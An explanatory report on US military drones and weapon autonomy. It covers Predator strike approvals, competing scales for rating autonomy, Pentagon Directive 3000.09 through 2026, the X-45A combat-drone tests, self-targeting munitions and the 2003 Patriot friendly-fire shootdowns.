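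Live video let DeLong, a general in Florida, approve the strike as it happened. He said he knew from the explosion that everybody in the vehicle was dead, but a seventh man, Abdul Rauf Nassib, survived. A Yemeni court later acquitted Nassib of involvement in the Cole bombing.

The two governments had agreed to keep the operation secret, and DeLong said the cover story was that a car had hit a land mine. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, broke the agreement two days later by praising the strike on CNN, which infuriated the Yemenis. A month after the attack, Rumsfeld still said, "I don't even concede there was a Yemen mission" (FAS, *December 2002 Intelligence News*, 2002). By then Condoleezza Rice, Bush's national security adviser, had publicly defended the strike, telling an interviewer that the president had given officials "broad authority" and that it raised no constitutional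 questions (Associated Press, 2002).

### The time it took to get permission

Attacks kept Predators from pursuing mobile targets, partly because of the wait for permission to fire. According to the *UAS Roadmap 2005*, the small number of missiles on each aircraft was another reason, and the lost time worried intelligence staffs.

While a crew waited for permission to strike, it had to keep the camera on the target or risk losing it, so it could not search for anything else. In the Omar mission, the Predator watched his home for two hours, followed the convoy, and had been over the second compound for about another hour when Deptula asked for a direct line to the CIA. That is at least three hours on one man, more than a fifth of an armed Predator's 14-hour endurance. But commanders spent part of that time tracking him rather than waiting for permission, and the Roadmap does not say how long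 permission usually took or how many targets escaped because of the wait.

Arming the Predator shortened the missile's flight, but issuing orders and consulting lawyers took as long as before. In September 2000 an unarmed Predator filmed a tall man in white near Kandahar who was probably Osama bin Laden. To attack him, officials would have had to issue orders, check coordinates and consult lawyers, and then wait for a cruise missile to fly from a submarine hundreds of miles away. A Hellfire launched from the Predator itself could reach its target in less than a minute.

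The CIA's standing authority removed one cause of delay, because nobody had to find the president before each strike. The military could also reduce delays by letting lower-ranking officers approve more kinds of target. Either change would have freed Predators sooner, but some of the waiting was useful. It gave an analyst time to admit he was unsure about Harithi, and the Americans time to phone an agent who knew the men in the truck were Bedouins.

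## Telling remote control, semi-autonomy and full autonomy apart

The 2005 roadmap used the Global Hawk as its example of autonomy and the Predator as its example of "pilot-in-the-loop" flight. That contrast covers how the two aircraft flew, but not who chose a target or launched a missile. Engineers, psychologists and officials have tried to define the categories more exactly, and they classify these two aircraft quite differently.

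### The ten levels of 2005

The directors of the armed services' research laboratories had adopted a scale of ten "autonomous control levels", and the planners used it in the roadmap. The chart gives only short labels, so the right-hand column below is an approximate reading of them.

| Level | Label | Rough meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Remotely guided | A person steers |
| 2 | Real-time health and diagnosis | The aircraft monitors its own condition |
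| 3 | Adapts to failures and flight conditions | It copes with a fault or bad air |
| 4 | Onboard route replan | It works out a new route in flight |
| 5 | Group coordination | Several aircraft coordinate their movements |
| 6 | Group tactical replan | The group changes its plan during a mission |
| 7 | Group tactical goals | People set a tactical aim and the group works out how to reach it |
| 8 | Distributed control | The group works without a central controller |
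| 9 | Group strategic goals | People set only a broad aim |
| 10 | Fully autonomous swarms | The whole group runs itself |

The chart shows the Predator at about Level 2 and the Global Hawk slightly higher. In an appendix, the planners wrote that the Global Hawk and DarkStar, a stealthy reconnaissance drone of the 1990s, had advanced autonomy "almost to Level 3". Both could diagnose their own faults in flight and adapt to failures much better than earlier aircraft.

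The planners used the Predator and the Global Hawk to illustrate opposite approaches, but the two were only about one level apart on the planners' own ten-level scale. This is partly because six of the levels concern groups of aircraft, and neither aircraft flew as part of a self-organising group. The other four levels cover everything a single aircraft might do, from being flown by hand to planning its own route.

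Flying without a pilot's hands on the controls also counts for little on the scale. DARPA's Condor flew itself, and its ground station had no stick or rudder pedals, but the planners described its autonomy as limited to managing its backup systems and choosing alternate runways. They gave more weight to how well an aircraft coped with the unexpected than to how long it could go without a command.

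Bowie and Isherwood's 2010 article in Air & Space Forces Magazine used a nine-level Air Force scale, on which the Predator was again at two but the Global Hawk was at four. They justified the higher figure by the aircraft's ability to "decide" (their quotation marks) whether to continue, divert or return to base and land. This ability resembles the roadmap's level four, replanning a route on board, but the computer only chose among stored responses. Whether the aircraft belongs at four depends on whether replanning requires the computer to devise a new route. Both men worked for the Global Hawk's manufacturer, which is a weak reason to prefer the planners' lower figure.

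### No level for firing

The labels for the ten levels cover an aircraft's condition, its route and its cooperation with other aircraft, but none mentions weapons. The planners covered target identification and weapons release separately, in a discussion of control stations that listed "weapons release authority" as a job for a member of the crew. The scale is most closely connected to weapons in the plans for unmanned combat aircraft, which aimed for at least level six. Those aircraft would have divided weapons among themselves, but this determines only which aircraft attacks which target, not who permits the attack.

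The levels don't measure how much a machine decides about killing. If a pilot steered a drone by hand but its computer fired at anything that looked like a tank, its flying would put it at level one, "remotely guided", below the Predator. A Global Hawk carrying a missile that only someone on the ground could fire would stay close to level three, although its computer would decide less about killing than the first drone's. A swarm of unarmed camera aircraft could reach level ten.

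The scale is reasonable for tracking progress in flight software, which research laboratories needed to do. But it would be a mistake to read "fully autonomous" at level ten as meaning a weapon that chooses whom to kill.

### Scales built around the person

An older scale starts from what is left for the human to do. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, engineers who studied remotely controlled undersea machines, devised it in the 1970s. Frost, Goebel and Celaya, in *A Briefing on Metrics and Risks for Autonomous Decision-Making in Aerospace Applications*, a survey from NASA's Ames Research Center, reproduce a later version of its ten levels. In plainer words, they are:

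| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help, so the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
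| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

Unlike the roadmap's levels, these can describe a missile launch. At level four, a computer might mark one truck on the screen and leave the rest to the crew. At level five, it would launch the missile once an officer approved. At level six, it would launch unless someone stopped it within, say, ten seconds. The line between a human in the loop and a human on the loop therefore falls between levels five and six.

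Level seven is harder to place because the answer depends on the action. A person who hears about a single missile launch afterwards is out of the loop, but a person who hears about each of a long series of small course corrections can still change the next one, and so is on the loop. The Global Hawk's crews supervised its flying in roughly this way.

Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens later argued for grading the automation of each function separately. They divided the work into gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. A designer can choose a different level of automation for each. A camera that takes pictures on a fixed schedule and sends them to a human analyst has a high level for gathering information and a low one for analysis.

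According to Frost and colleagues, the three researchers wrote out the ten levels only for deciding because they expected the technology for the other kinds of work to change and had little evidence on how automating them affected people. They also proposed a test for choosing a level. The designer first considers how the automation will affect the operator's mental workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and skill, then how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be. By this test, a computer that is excellent at finding tanks might still deserve a low level if its operators would stop checking its answers. But the researchers conceded that they had no rule for weighing the criteria, so two careful designers could choose different levels for the same machine.

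### Automatic or autonomous?

Bruce Clough, who worked on drone autonomy at the Air Force Research Laboratory, distinguished "automatic" from "autonomous", words that people often use interchangeably. In his usage, an automatic system, such as an autopilot, carries out a plan exactly as programmed, while an autonomous system can decide on an action without outside influence.

A Predator flying from one waypoint to the next was automatic by Clough's test. The Global Hawk is a borderline case because its computer chose how to respond to a fault, but only from a stored list of responses.

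Other writers did not follow this distinction. Frost and colleagues treat automation as a part of autonomy, so an autopilot has a little autonomy. The Defense Science Board, a committee of outside experts that advises the Secretary of Defense, went further in 2012 and counted any capability that people delegate to a machine as autonomous, which includes even the Predator's autopilot. The claim that the Predator had autonomous functions can therefore be true by one Pentagon document's definition and false by another's, even when the writers agree on what the aircraft could do.

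Clough's laboratory first tried a measure from Los Alamos National Laboratory that scored simple robots on how well they moved, acquired energy and protected themselves. The Air Force researchers could plot an ant, a toaster and a human being on the same chart, but found that the measure did not work for drones. They then made their own chart with eleven levels, from zero for a remotely piloted vehicle to ten for a completely autonomous one. Each level had separate descriptions for observing, orienting, deciding and acting, the four stages in Air Force officer John Boyd's model of combat decisions.

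The Air Force scales in circulation had nine, ten or eleven levels. The roadmap's version began at one and the laboratory's at zero, so "level two" means little unless the scale is named. The Army adopted the laboratory's chart but had to rewrite parts of it for small drones flying over cities.

A working group of government and industry experts, led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tried to avoid ranking machines on a single scale. Its framework, which dates from the early 2000s, scores a machine on three things: how complex its mission is, how difficult its environment is, and how independent it is of people. A Global Hawk flying at 60,000 feet needed little human help, but it also had few obstacles to deal with. A ground robot that needed just as little help in a crowded market would be doing something much harder, a difference that the NIST framework can record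 but the roadmap's scale can't.

The framework still does not treat weapons separately. Under it, finding and attacking a target would make a mission more complex, as would photographing a hundred sites in bad weather.

### Scoring the two aircraft function by function

The table below uses Sheridan's levels to give rough scores for how people and computers divided five functions around 2005. Level 7 is the closest fit wherever a computer acted while the crew watched and could change its instructions.

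| Function | Predator | Global Hawk |
|---|---|---|
| Flying | 1 for take-off and landing, about 7 on autopilot | About 7 throughout |
| Routing | 1 | 1 for the planned route and changes to it, about 7 after a fault |
| Finding targets | 1 | 1 |
| Approving a strike | 1 | 1, for strikes by other aircraft |
| Firing | 1 | No weapons |

The largest difference is in take-off and landing. In the middle of a flight, the two were much closer than their reputations suggest.

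Both aircraft score one in the table for finding targets. The Global Hawk could photograph a list of places without anyone pointing its camera, so Parasuraman and his colleagues would give it about a seven for gathering information. But analysts had to recognise a tank in the pictures, and the table scores that step because it is the one where a mistake could kill the wrong people.

Losing the data link changes some of the scores. A Predator without its link could neither inform its crew nor receive orders, which is close to level ten for flying and routing, even though its computer had gained no new ability and was only following a stored route. Sheridan's levels measure how far a machine acts without people, not how much it works out for itself, which is the subject of Clough's distinction.

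Averaging the scores would hide which functions are automated. A Predator on autopilot scores seven for flying and one for each of the other four functions, an average of 2.2. A hypothetical aircraft could be flown by hand and have its targets found and approved by people, but let a computer choose when to launch the missile. It would score seven for firing and one for each of the other four functions, also an average of 2.2.

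Rating the autonomy of an existing aircraft is easier than deciding how to divide the work in a new one. Frost and colleagues report that National Academy of Sciences reviewers, who examined a study of future unmanned combat aircraft, warned that engineers had no adequate, systematic way to divide functions between people and machines. The reviewers also rejected the Office of Naval Research's aim of complete autonomy for every future drone as unrealistic.

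### The case for abandoning levels

The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (July 2012) recommended that the Pentagon stop using levels of autonomy. A task force had reviewed many of the studies the department had paid for and found them "not particularly helpful to the autonomy design process". It also called the levels counterproductive.

Its main objection was that a single level of autonomy cannot describe a whole aircraft. An aircraft performs many functions at once, some under close human control and some not, and the division changes between take-off, patrol and landing. During a Predator attack, for example, the autopilot might hold the aircraft's course while the sensor operator aimed the laser and the pilot waited for permission to fire.

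The task force also thought that the Pentagon had misread Sheridan, who had offered his levels as a way to describe how a person and a computer were sharing work at a given moment. The armed services had treated them as development goals, assuming that a higher level meant a better aircraft. Programme managers then paid for cleverer software when they should have been asking which combination of people and software would do the job best. According to the Defense Science Board, this produced brittle machines, which worked well in the conditions their designers had expected but needed extra staff in any others.

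The board proposed to look at each design in three ways:

- by the people involved, from the operator of one aircraft up to the commander of a mission
- by the stage of the mission, since a computer might take over the landing but not the search
- by what the automation might make worse elsewhere in the system

The board drew several examples from the Predator and other drones. The Predator collected so much data that the military needed 30 percent more analysts to sort through it, but only 5 percent of the data reached soldiers on foot. Planners had expected drones to keep about 20 patrols going, but demand rose to 85 around the clock. It was not unusual for a single patrol to need 170 people. In one case the Air Force had automated too little. The board wrote that leaving take-off and landing to the Predator's computer could cut its operating costs by 30 percent.

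These arguments are convincing as advice to engineers, and the function table above depends on the same idea, that people should assign control one task at a time. As a guide to who decides on an attack, though, the board's framework shares some of the weakness of the scale it was meant to replace, because it does not list weapons release as a separate function for any role. The operator moves the vehicle, uses the sensors, communicates and monitors the aircraft's condition. The team leader plans, and the mission commander assesses the situation and makes decisions.

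The board also insisted that there are no fully autonomous systems, just as there are no fully autonomous soldiers, because people supervise every machine "at some level". That is true, but the standard is so low that even someone who switches on a weapon and goes home would meet it. The Pentagon had asked the task force to find ways of using autonomy more aggressively, and its members worried that fear of uncontrolled machines was holding the technology back, so they had a reason to stress human supervision and say little about how weak it could be.

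### "Remotely piloted aircraft"

Around 2010 the Air Force began to call its larger drones "remotely piloted aircraft", or RPAs. The new name indicates that a trained pilot is in charge, which was true of the Predator, while "unmanned" and "drone" can suggest that nobody is.

The term "remotely piloted aircraft" (RPA) suits the Global Hawk much less well. In Air & Space Forces Magazine, Bowie and Isherwood call both aircraft RPAs, but they report that Global Hawks had landed safely after engine failures and lost links without any further input from a pilot. An aircraft that can do this is not remotely piloted in the ordinary sense. Its "pilot" was supervising a computer at about level seven on Sheridan's scale.

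The term "remotely piloted" only partly fits the Global Hawk, because crews had begun redirecting it during its missions but did not fly it. The term also does not indicate whether a drone was armed, since it covers the armed Predator, the unarmed Global Hawk and, in Bowie and Isherwood's article, thousands of small Army drones.

### Where the armed Predator falls under Directive 3000.09

Four months after the Defense Science Board's report, the Pentagon adopted definitions based on how a weapon's targets are selected and engaged, not on how an aircraft is flown. Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued them on 21 November 2012 in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. An autonomous weapon system, in the central definition quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, is one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator".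 A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or groups of targets, that a human has selected.

The directive did not exist when the Predator first carried missiles in combat, so applying it to the aircraft of 2005 relies on hindsight, but is still useful. The armed Predator fails both parts of the directive's test for an autonomous weapon, because people selected the target and the pilot launched the missile. Arming the missile was the closest step to "activating" it, but this only made a launch possible.

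Whether the Predator was a semi-autonomous weapon depends on the missile. The heat-seeking Stinger fits the description well, since the crew chose its target but did not guide it after launch. "Semi-autonomous" probably overstates the Hellfire's independence, because the sensor operator helped guide it with the laser after launch.

The table compares the real Predator with three imaginary versions.

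| Aircraft | Who selects the target | Who launches | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predator with Hellfires, as flown | People | Pilot | Semi-autonomous at most |
| The same aircraft, taking off and landing by itself | People | Pilot | Unchanged |
| A version that attacks tanks by itself while a pilot watches and can stop it | Computer | Computer | Autonomous, under human supervision |
| A hand-flown version that attacks tanks by itself, with no way to stop it | Computer | Computer | Autonomous |

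Automatic landing does not change an aircraft's category, although it would raise its score for flying. The hand-flown version in the last row would be at the bottom of the roadmap's scale but counts as fully autonomous here, because having a pilot at the controls does not determine who controls the weapon. The directive also covers aircraft that the Air Force's new name might seem to exclude. The revised text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), includes "armed platforms that are remotely operated" in its policy on autonomous and semi-autonomous functions.

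The Global Hawk, the Pentagon's own example of autonomy in 2005, was not an autonomous weapon because it was not a weapon at all.

The directive's definitions depend heavily on the word "select". If an automatic tracker following a car drifted onto a bus, the missile would hit the bus, which nobody had chosen. The weapon would still not be autonomous by design, because the crew had selected a target and the tracker had malfunctioned.

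A harder case to classify is software that searches the video and marks a vehicle as hostile for an officer to approve an attack. If the officer clicks "yes" after two seconds, a human has formally selected the target, though the software found the vehicle and labelled it hostile. The directive's categories record who selected the target but not how much that person knew. People can also select badly without a computer's help. The operators at Zhawar Kili, for example, did not know the names of the three men they chose to kill.

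### Which text applies in late 2026

Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks signed the reissued directive on 25 January 2023, cancelling the 2012 version. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), an official news article, reported that the directive's core was unchanged and attributed the revision to advances in technology, a reorganised department and a different security environment. The department also has to reissue its directives at set intervals, according to its *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed the January 2023 update as the latest. It added that international forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons, so the American categories bind only the Pentagon.

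On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11. The memorandum gave the defense secretary 90 days to issue an updated directive and required yearly reviews after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the Washington research institute CSIS. Senator Ruben Gallego's office quotes one aim of the memorandum, to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". A week after the signing, Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the department would limit the risks if a new directive shortened testing or reduced commanders' and operators' ability to use their own judgement about force.

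The 90-day deadline was 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. On 24 July, Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, described the update as pending and complained that people routinely confuse the directive's categories. The 2023 text is the latest version that can be confirmed, but a newer one may have replaced it by October 2026.

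A new text could change the definitions. CSIS wants the Pentagon to treat a software-driven kill chain as a weapon system in its own right. The program that marks a vehicle for an officer's approval would then be part of the weapon, even if a person still launched the missile. For the Predator, officials would have to examine the analysts, chat rooms and chain of approval together with the aircraft.

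The Pentagon has also been revising its separate doctrine on choosing targets. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, carrying a Bloomberg report, describes a version approved in April 2026. That version defines current practice as "human in the loop", in which a person initiates each action, and describes future systems in which AI initiates actions "with human monitoring". This would be a move from level five or below to level six or seven on Sheridan's scale. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

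## Combat aircraft and missiles built to decide more

In 2005 Boeing was testing an unmanned jet, the X-45A, whose software could plan an attack and then wait for a pilot on the ground to approve it. The aircraft was never used in combat. Some weapons already in service left fewer decisions to people than the X-45A did, but the Predator and the Global Hawk were not among them.

### The X-45A

DARPA began the X-45A programme to show that unmanned aircraft could attack air defences, the radars and missile launchers that guard an enemy's airspace. The *UAS Roadmap 2005* lists attacking air defences among the jobs with the highest losses of crews and aircraft in Vietnam and the Arab-Israeli wars. Boeing finished the first of two X-45As in September 2000, and it flew in May 2002, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Boeing X-45A J-UCAS*. The Air Force and the Navy had separate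 projects for unmanned combat aircraft until fiscal year 2004, when the Pentagon combined them under DARPA as the Joint Unmanned Combat Air Systems programme (J-UCAS). The two prototype designs were Boeing's X-45A and Northrop Grumman's X-47A.

The X-45A's first bomb tests took place in the spring of 2004. The Air Force Test Center's *X-45A Joint Unmanned Combat Aerial System Performed Weapons Release Test* dates the weapon release test to 20 March and the first hit on a ground target to 18 April, with a 250-pound guided bomb that contained no explosive. The bomb steered by GPS, according to the *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles*, an online reference work. Such a bomb flies to coordinates it receives before release, so the test showed that the X-45A could carry and drop a weapon accurately but did little to test whether it could find a target.

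On 1 August 2004 one person on the ground, whom Boeing calls a pilot-operator, controlled both X-45As in flight at the same time. Boeing (2004) reports that the aircraft took off one after the other and joined up over the test range. A Predator needed two people for one aircraft. Nobody can fly two jets by hand at once, so the X-45As had to steer themselves. Tests the following year covered how they would divide an attack.

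### Two aircraft sharing an attack

The Air Force Test Center's *The X-45A Unmanned Combat Air Vehicle Made its First Flight* describes a flight on 4 February 2005 in which the two X-45As were alerted to a simulated anti-aircraft site while on patrol. Their software compared the two aircraft's positions, fuel and simulated weapons to determine which was better placed to attack. That aircraft changed course, and the pilot on the ground consented to the strike. A second simulated site, which was disguised, then appeared, and the other X-45A attacked it.

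It is unclear how much the aircraft did to find the targets. The Air Force Test Center's *Boeing X-45A UCAVs Flew Simulated Combat Missions* (2021) says they identified both threats autonomously, which is hard to reconcile with an alert from elsewhere. Either way, the targets were simulated, so the test could not show whether the software would recognise a real missile site in a real landscape.

Boeing (2005) announced in June that an X-45A had also changed its own route during a flight. When several simulated missile radars came on, the aircraft planned a new route that kept it out of the missiles' range. It then attacked its simulated target, "always managed by the pilot-operator".

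The programme ended with a more complicated mission that summer. According to Boeing's *Two Boeing X-45As Complete Graduation Combat Demonstration* (2005), the aircraft set out to destroy radars and launchers that people had identified beforehand, and evaded a new threat that appeared. The software again picked which aircraft would attack, and that aircraft simulated dropping its weapons after the pilot authorised the attack. According to the *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles*, the operator also changed the targets' order of priority during the flight, and the software replanned accordingly.

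The table combines these accounts of the 2005 tests.

| Decision | Who or what made it |
|---|---|
| What the mission was and which targets it began with | People, before take-off |
| How to fly around a new missile site | Software |
| Which of the two aircraft should attack | Software, from position, fuel and weapons |
| Which targets mattered most | People, who could change the order in flight |
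| Whether to attack | The pilot-operator |

Cole gave a different account in a short note of August 2005, writing that the pilot merely monitored the aircraft and could have interrupted them at any time, which would put him on the loop. Boeing's account puts him in the loop, because the aircraft attacked only after he had authorised it. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force likewise says that he checked the software's plan first. Boeing's version is more likely to be right, since Boeing ran the test and had an incentive to advertise as much autonomy as it truthfully could. Cole's description does fit the flying, which the aircraft did by themselves from take-off to landing.

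On Sheridan's scale the X-45A's attacks were therefore at about level five, where the computer acts on its own suggestion if a person approves. This was a change from the Predator, whose crew had to work out every attack themselves. But the pilot's approval was easier to give than it would be in a war, because the target was simulated and there was no chance that the radar belonged to somebody else.

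The Pentagon planned to continue with two much larger aircraft, the X-45C and the X-47B, which were due to fly in 2007. It ended the joint programme in early 2006, before the X-45C had flown. The Navy kept the X-47B, which landed on an aircraft carrier in 2013.

The published test results were good, so software failure probably didn't cause the cancellation. Cost may have mattered more. The Roadmap records that the services first wanted an aircraft for a third of the price of the crewed Joint Strike Fighter, but then more than doubled the required range and payload. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Will We Have an Unmanned Armada?* (2005), Lieutenant General Donald Hoffman, an Air Force acquisition official, argued that an aircraft big enough to hold a pilot might as well have one. He said that leaving out the ejection seat and displays saved money, but the secure links that replaced them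 cost about as much.

The Air Force later returned to the idea with uncrewed escorts for its fighters. The first two prototypes, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A, flew in 2025.

### Why the planners wanted more autonomy

The Roadmap forecast that drones would progress from jamming radars to bombing ground targets and then to fighting other aircraft. It said this progress depended on more autonomy, mainly because such missions involve a "large number of decisions in a short span".

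The X-45C's planned top speed was 460 knots, or about 237 metres per second. With a two-second satellite delay like the Predator's, it would travel about 470 metres before a pilot's correction reached it. If the pilot thought for ten seconds first, the aircraft would travel another 2.4 km. A Predator loitering at 70 knots covers only about 360 metres in ten seconds, so its crew has more time to discuss what they are looking at.

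The argument for letting the computer decide is much stronger for flying than for attacking. An aircraft that has just come within range of a missile has to turn at once, and an unnecessary turn does little harm. A newly detected radar site will usually still be there half a minute later, so the pilot has time to approve an attack. The X-45A tests divided the work this way, with the software dodging the threat by itself and the pilot approving the attack. The case for letting the computer fire is better in air combat, because both sides are moving fast and a pilot who has to wait for a satellite link may lose.

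Besides speed, the planners had two reasons for wanting aircraft to decide more for themselves. They wanted the people on the ground to become supervisors, so that fewer of them could run more aircraft. They were also short of radio capacity. The Roadmap predicted that onboard computers would eventually outgrow the data links, and that drones would then interpret their own pictures and send down only the results.

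If the aircraft sent down only results, people would be approving something different, even if they still decided whether to fire. A Predator's crew looked at a truck and decided what it was, while the later aircraft would send its crew a message that it had found a missile launcher, perhaps with a small picture attached. The planners partly recognized this problem. They wrote that people would have to trust the aircraft to do more, and that keeping this trust would require displays of the aircraft's planned actions. Such displays would help an operator predict what the aircraft would do, but would not help him check whether it had identified the target correctly.

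### How the forecasts turned out

The Roadmap forecast that software able to recognise large numbers of military vehicles would be ready for use between 2005 and 2010. It also said that software was generally worse than people at recognising patterns. In 2017 the Pentagon set up Project Maven to get software to pick out objects in drone video, because analysts were still doing most of this by eye. Laboratories may well have had programs that could recognise tanks in good conditions before 2010, but software that armed forces could rely on in ordinary drone video took much longer than the planners expected.

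They were bolder about computing power. They put the human brain's speed at 100 million million instructions per second (100 million MIPS) and its memory at 100 million megabytes, and gave several dates for matching it:

- Supercomputers, then within a factor of ten, could reach human level by about 2015.
- Microprocessors would reach human speed around 2015, if they kept improving at the usual rate.
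- A computer the size of a PC, with both the speed and the memory, would be ready to fly between 2025 and 2030.
- A processor with human speed would cost about $10,000 by 2030.

Some of these forecasts were too cautious about raw calculating speed. IBM's Blue Gene/L supercomputer passed 100 trillion calculations per second in 2005, the year of the Roadmap. The best single graphics cards of 2015 managed less than a tenth of that speed, but Nvidia's RTX 5090, released in 2025 at about $2,000, roughly reaches it. The comparison is loose, since a graphics card's calculations are simpler than the instructions the planners were counting. The planners' advice to let the commercial market develop the processors was sound, because the market for video games drove much of that development.

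The planners' argument was weak where it assumed that faster computers would bring fighting skill. They wrote that once a combat drone had a fast enough computer, the equivalent of the Navy's Top Gun fighter school would be "a post-flight download in seconds". Software can be copied in seconds, but somebody first has to produce software that fights as well as a good pilot, and faster processors don't provide that. Elsewhere in the document, the planners admitted that nobody knew how much code would amount to thinking. The Air Force had already been disappointed in the 1980s, when it tried to build a robotic assistant for fighter pilots, and it blamed the processors of the time.

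The Roadmap also gave a timetable for when drones might begin to supplement or replace crewed aircraft. The table compares part of it, as summarised by Air & Space Forces Magazine, with what happened.

| Forecast period | Job for drones | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2005-10 | Attacking air defences, in place of the EA-6B jamming aircraft | J-UCAS ended in 2006, and the Navy bought a crewed replacement, the EA-18G |
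| 2010-15 | Collecting radio and radar signals with the Global Hawk | A version with this equipment entered service in 2011 |
| 2010-15 | Patrolling the sea | The Navy first deployed the Triton, based on the Global Hawk, in 2020 |
| 2015-20 | Refuelling other aircraft in flight | A test version of the MQ-25 first refuelled a fighter in 2021 |
| 2020-25 | Air combat, in place of the F-15 and F-16 | Pilots still fly both |

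The forecasts for unarmed drones came true, some of them late, but those that required a drone to fight mostly did not. Technology was only part of the reason. The magazine also listed officials' reluctance to let a machine control weapons release among the main obstacles. General Jumper, who had pushed to arm the Predator, was also cautious about using drones in air combat. He wanted proof that a drone would be as good as a trained pilot, but said he would accept one that could do the job.

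### Weapons that picked their own targets

By 2005, designers had already automated the choice of target in several weapons that fly once and explode. Such weapons have a simpler job than a combat aircraft that returns, which has to do many things well.

Israel's Harpy was the clearest case. It is a loitering munition, a small propeller aircraft carrying a warhead, which crews launch from a truck towards an area where they expect enemy radars. It circles there until it detects a radar signal that matches its stored list of hostile types, then dives at the transmitter and explodes. People choose the area and the list before launch, but nobody approves the particular radar it attacks. The Harpy is therefore an autonomous weapon under the definition the Pentagon adopted in 2012.

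Radars were natural first targets because an air-defence radar has to transmit to work, and each type has a recognisable signal. The Harpy therefore does not need to interpret images. However, the signal identifies only the type of radar, not who is standing beside it, and it can mislead if both sides own the same equipment.

Tanks do not broadcast a signal that a missile can easily follow, so the Low Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS), the small American cruise missile that lost to the Hellfire as a weapon for the Predator, was meant to find vehicles by their shape. Its laser scanned the ground and measured the distance to each point to produce a three-dimensional outline. Its computer compared this outline with stored models of vehicles such as missile launchers, and the missile attacked if the match was close enough. The Air Force tested LOCAAS but never put it into service.

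Shape is a less reliable guide to a target than a radar signal, and even a low error rate can produce many false targets when most vehicles are harmless. Suppose a search missile flies over 500 civilian trucks and five missile launchers, recognises every launcher, and mistakes 1% of the trucks for launchers. It will find ten apparent launchers, five of which are trucks, so if it can attack only once, it has an even chance of hitting a truck.

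DARPA's Long Gun, another missile that would search an area for targets, was still only a plan, but it included a person in the loop to guard against this. The *UAS Roadmap 2005* describes a data link through which an operator would confirm what the missile had found, approve the attack and assess the damage. The missile would be able to stay up for more than 30 hours, so waiting a minute for an answer would make little difference. However, it would depend on a link that an enemy might jam.

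At least one American drone was also due to carry a weapon that made the final choice of target itself. According to the Roadmap, the Army ordered 18 new Hunters that could carry the BLU-108, a canister that throws out four small warheads. Each warhead has a sensor and fires when it detects a vehicle below, so a person chooses which group of vehicles to attack but not which vehicles in it are hit. The warheads search a small patch of ground for only seconds, which gives the person releasing them a fairly good idea of what they might hit, and a much better one than someone launching a Harpy, which can search for hours.

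| Weapon | What people chose | How it found a target | Position in 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | The area and the types of radar | Matched radar signals | In service |
| LOCAAS | The area and the types of vehicle | Matched three-dimensional shapes | In testing |
| BLU-108 | The spot for release | Sensed a vehicle below | In service |
| Long Gun | The area, and then each target | Searched with infrared and ordinary cameras | Planned |

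Munitions that selected their own targets therefore existed while crews were still aiming the Predator's Hellfires by laser. Only the BLU-108s planned for the Hunter had any connection to the well-known drones.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The deadliest errors involving automatic targeting in these years came from the Patriot, a ground-based Army system that fires missiles at incoming missiles and aircraft. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 in separate incidents, killing three airmen.

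CNAS (2017) calls the Patriot missile system one of the first American weapons with "lethal autonomy". The paper comes from a Washington research institute, and its author is a psychologist who first worked with the Patriot in the late 1970s. The system has two modes. In semi-automatic mode, the computer makes recommendations, but a soldier has to act before a missile launches. In automatic mode, the computer can launch missiles by itself, though the crew can stop it.

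Engineers automated the Patriot for the same reason that the Roadmap later gave for combat drones. To illustrate with round numbers, a missile flying towards a battery at 700 metres per second might first appear on its radar 35 km away. If the defenders want to destroy it at least 10 km out, they have about 36 seconds before it reaches that point. Their own missile needs perhaps ten seconds to get there, which leaves the crew about 25 seconds to notice the target, decide what it is and fire. In a mass attack, the crew would have to do this for several missiles at once.

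Iraq did not mount an attack of that kind. The Defense Science Board (2005), in the public summary of a classified report, counted nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened areas that Patriots defended. The Patriots engaged all nine, and certainly destroyed eight and probably the ninth. The board called this a substantial success. But coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties over the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile.

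The Patriot system mistook one of the two aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes on radars, and the other for a ballistic missile. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory found that 18 percent of all Patriot engagements were friendly-fire incidents and called the rate unacceptable. That figure matches two aircraft out of eleven targets, the other nine being Iraqi missiles. Measured against 41,000 sorties, the two losses amount to about one in 20,000 flights. When nearly everything in the sky is friendly, even a tiny error rate per flight can make friendly aircraft a large share of the targets.

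Task force members heard from the Army's inspector general and the Air Force's own investigators, and warned that the exact causes were often impossible to establish. They described three weaknesses:

- The electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft, in which the battery sends a coded query and the aircraft replies, "performed very poorly".
- Batteries had little contact with other radars that might have recognised the aircraft.
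- The Patriot's way of operating did not suit the war.

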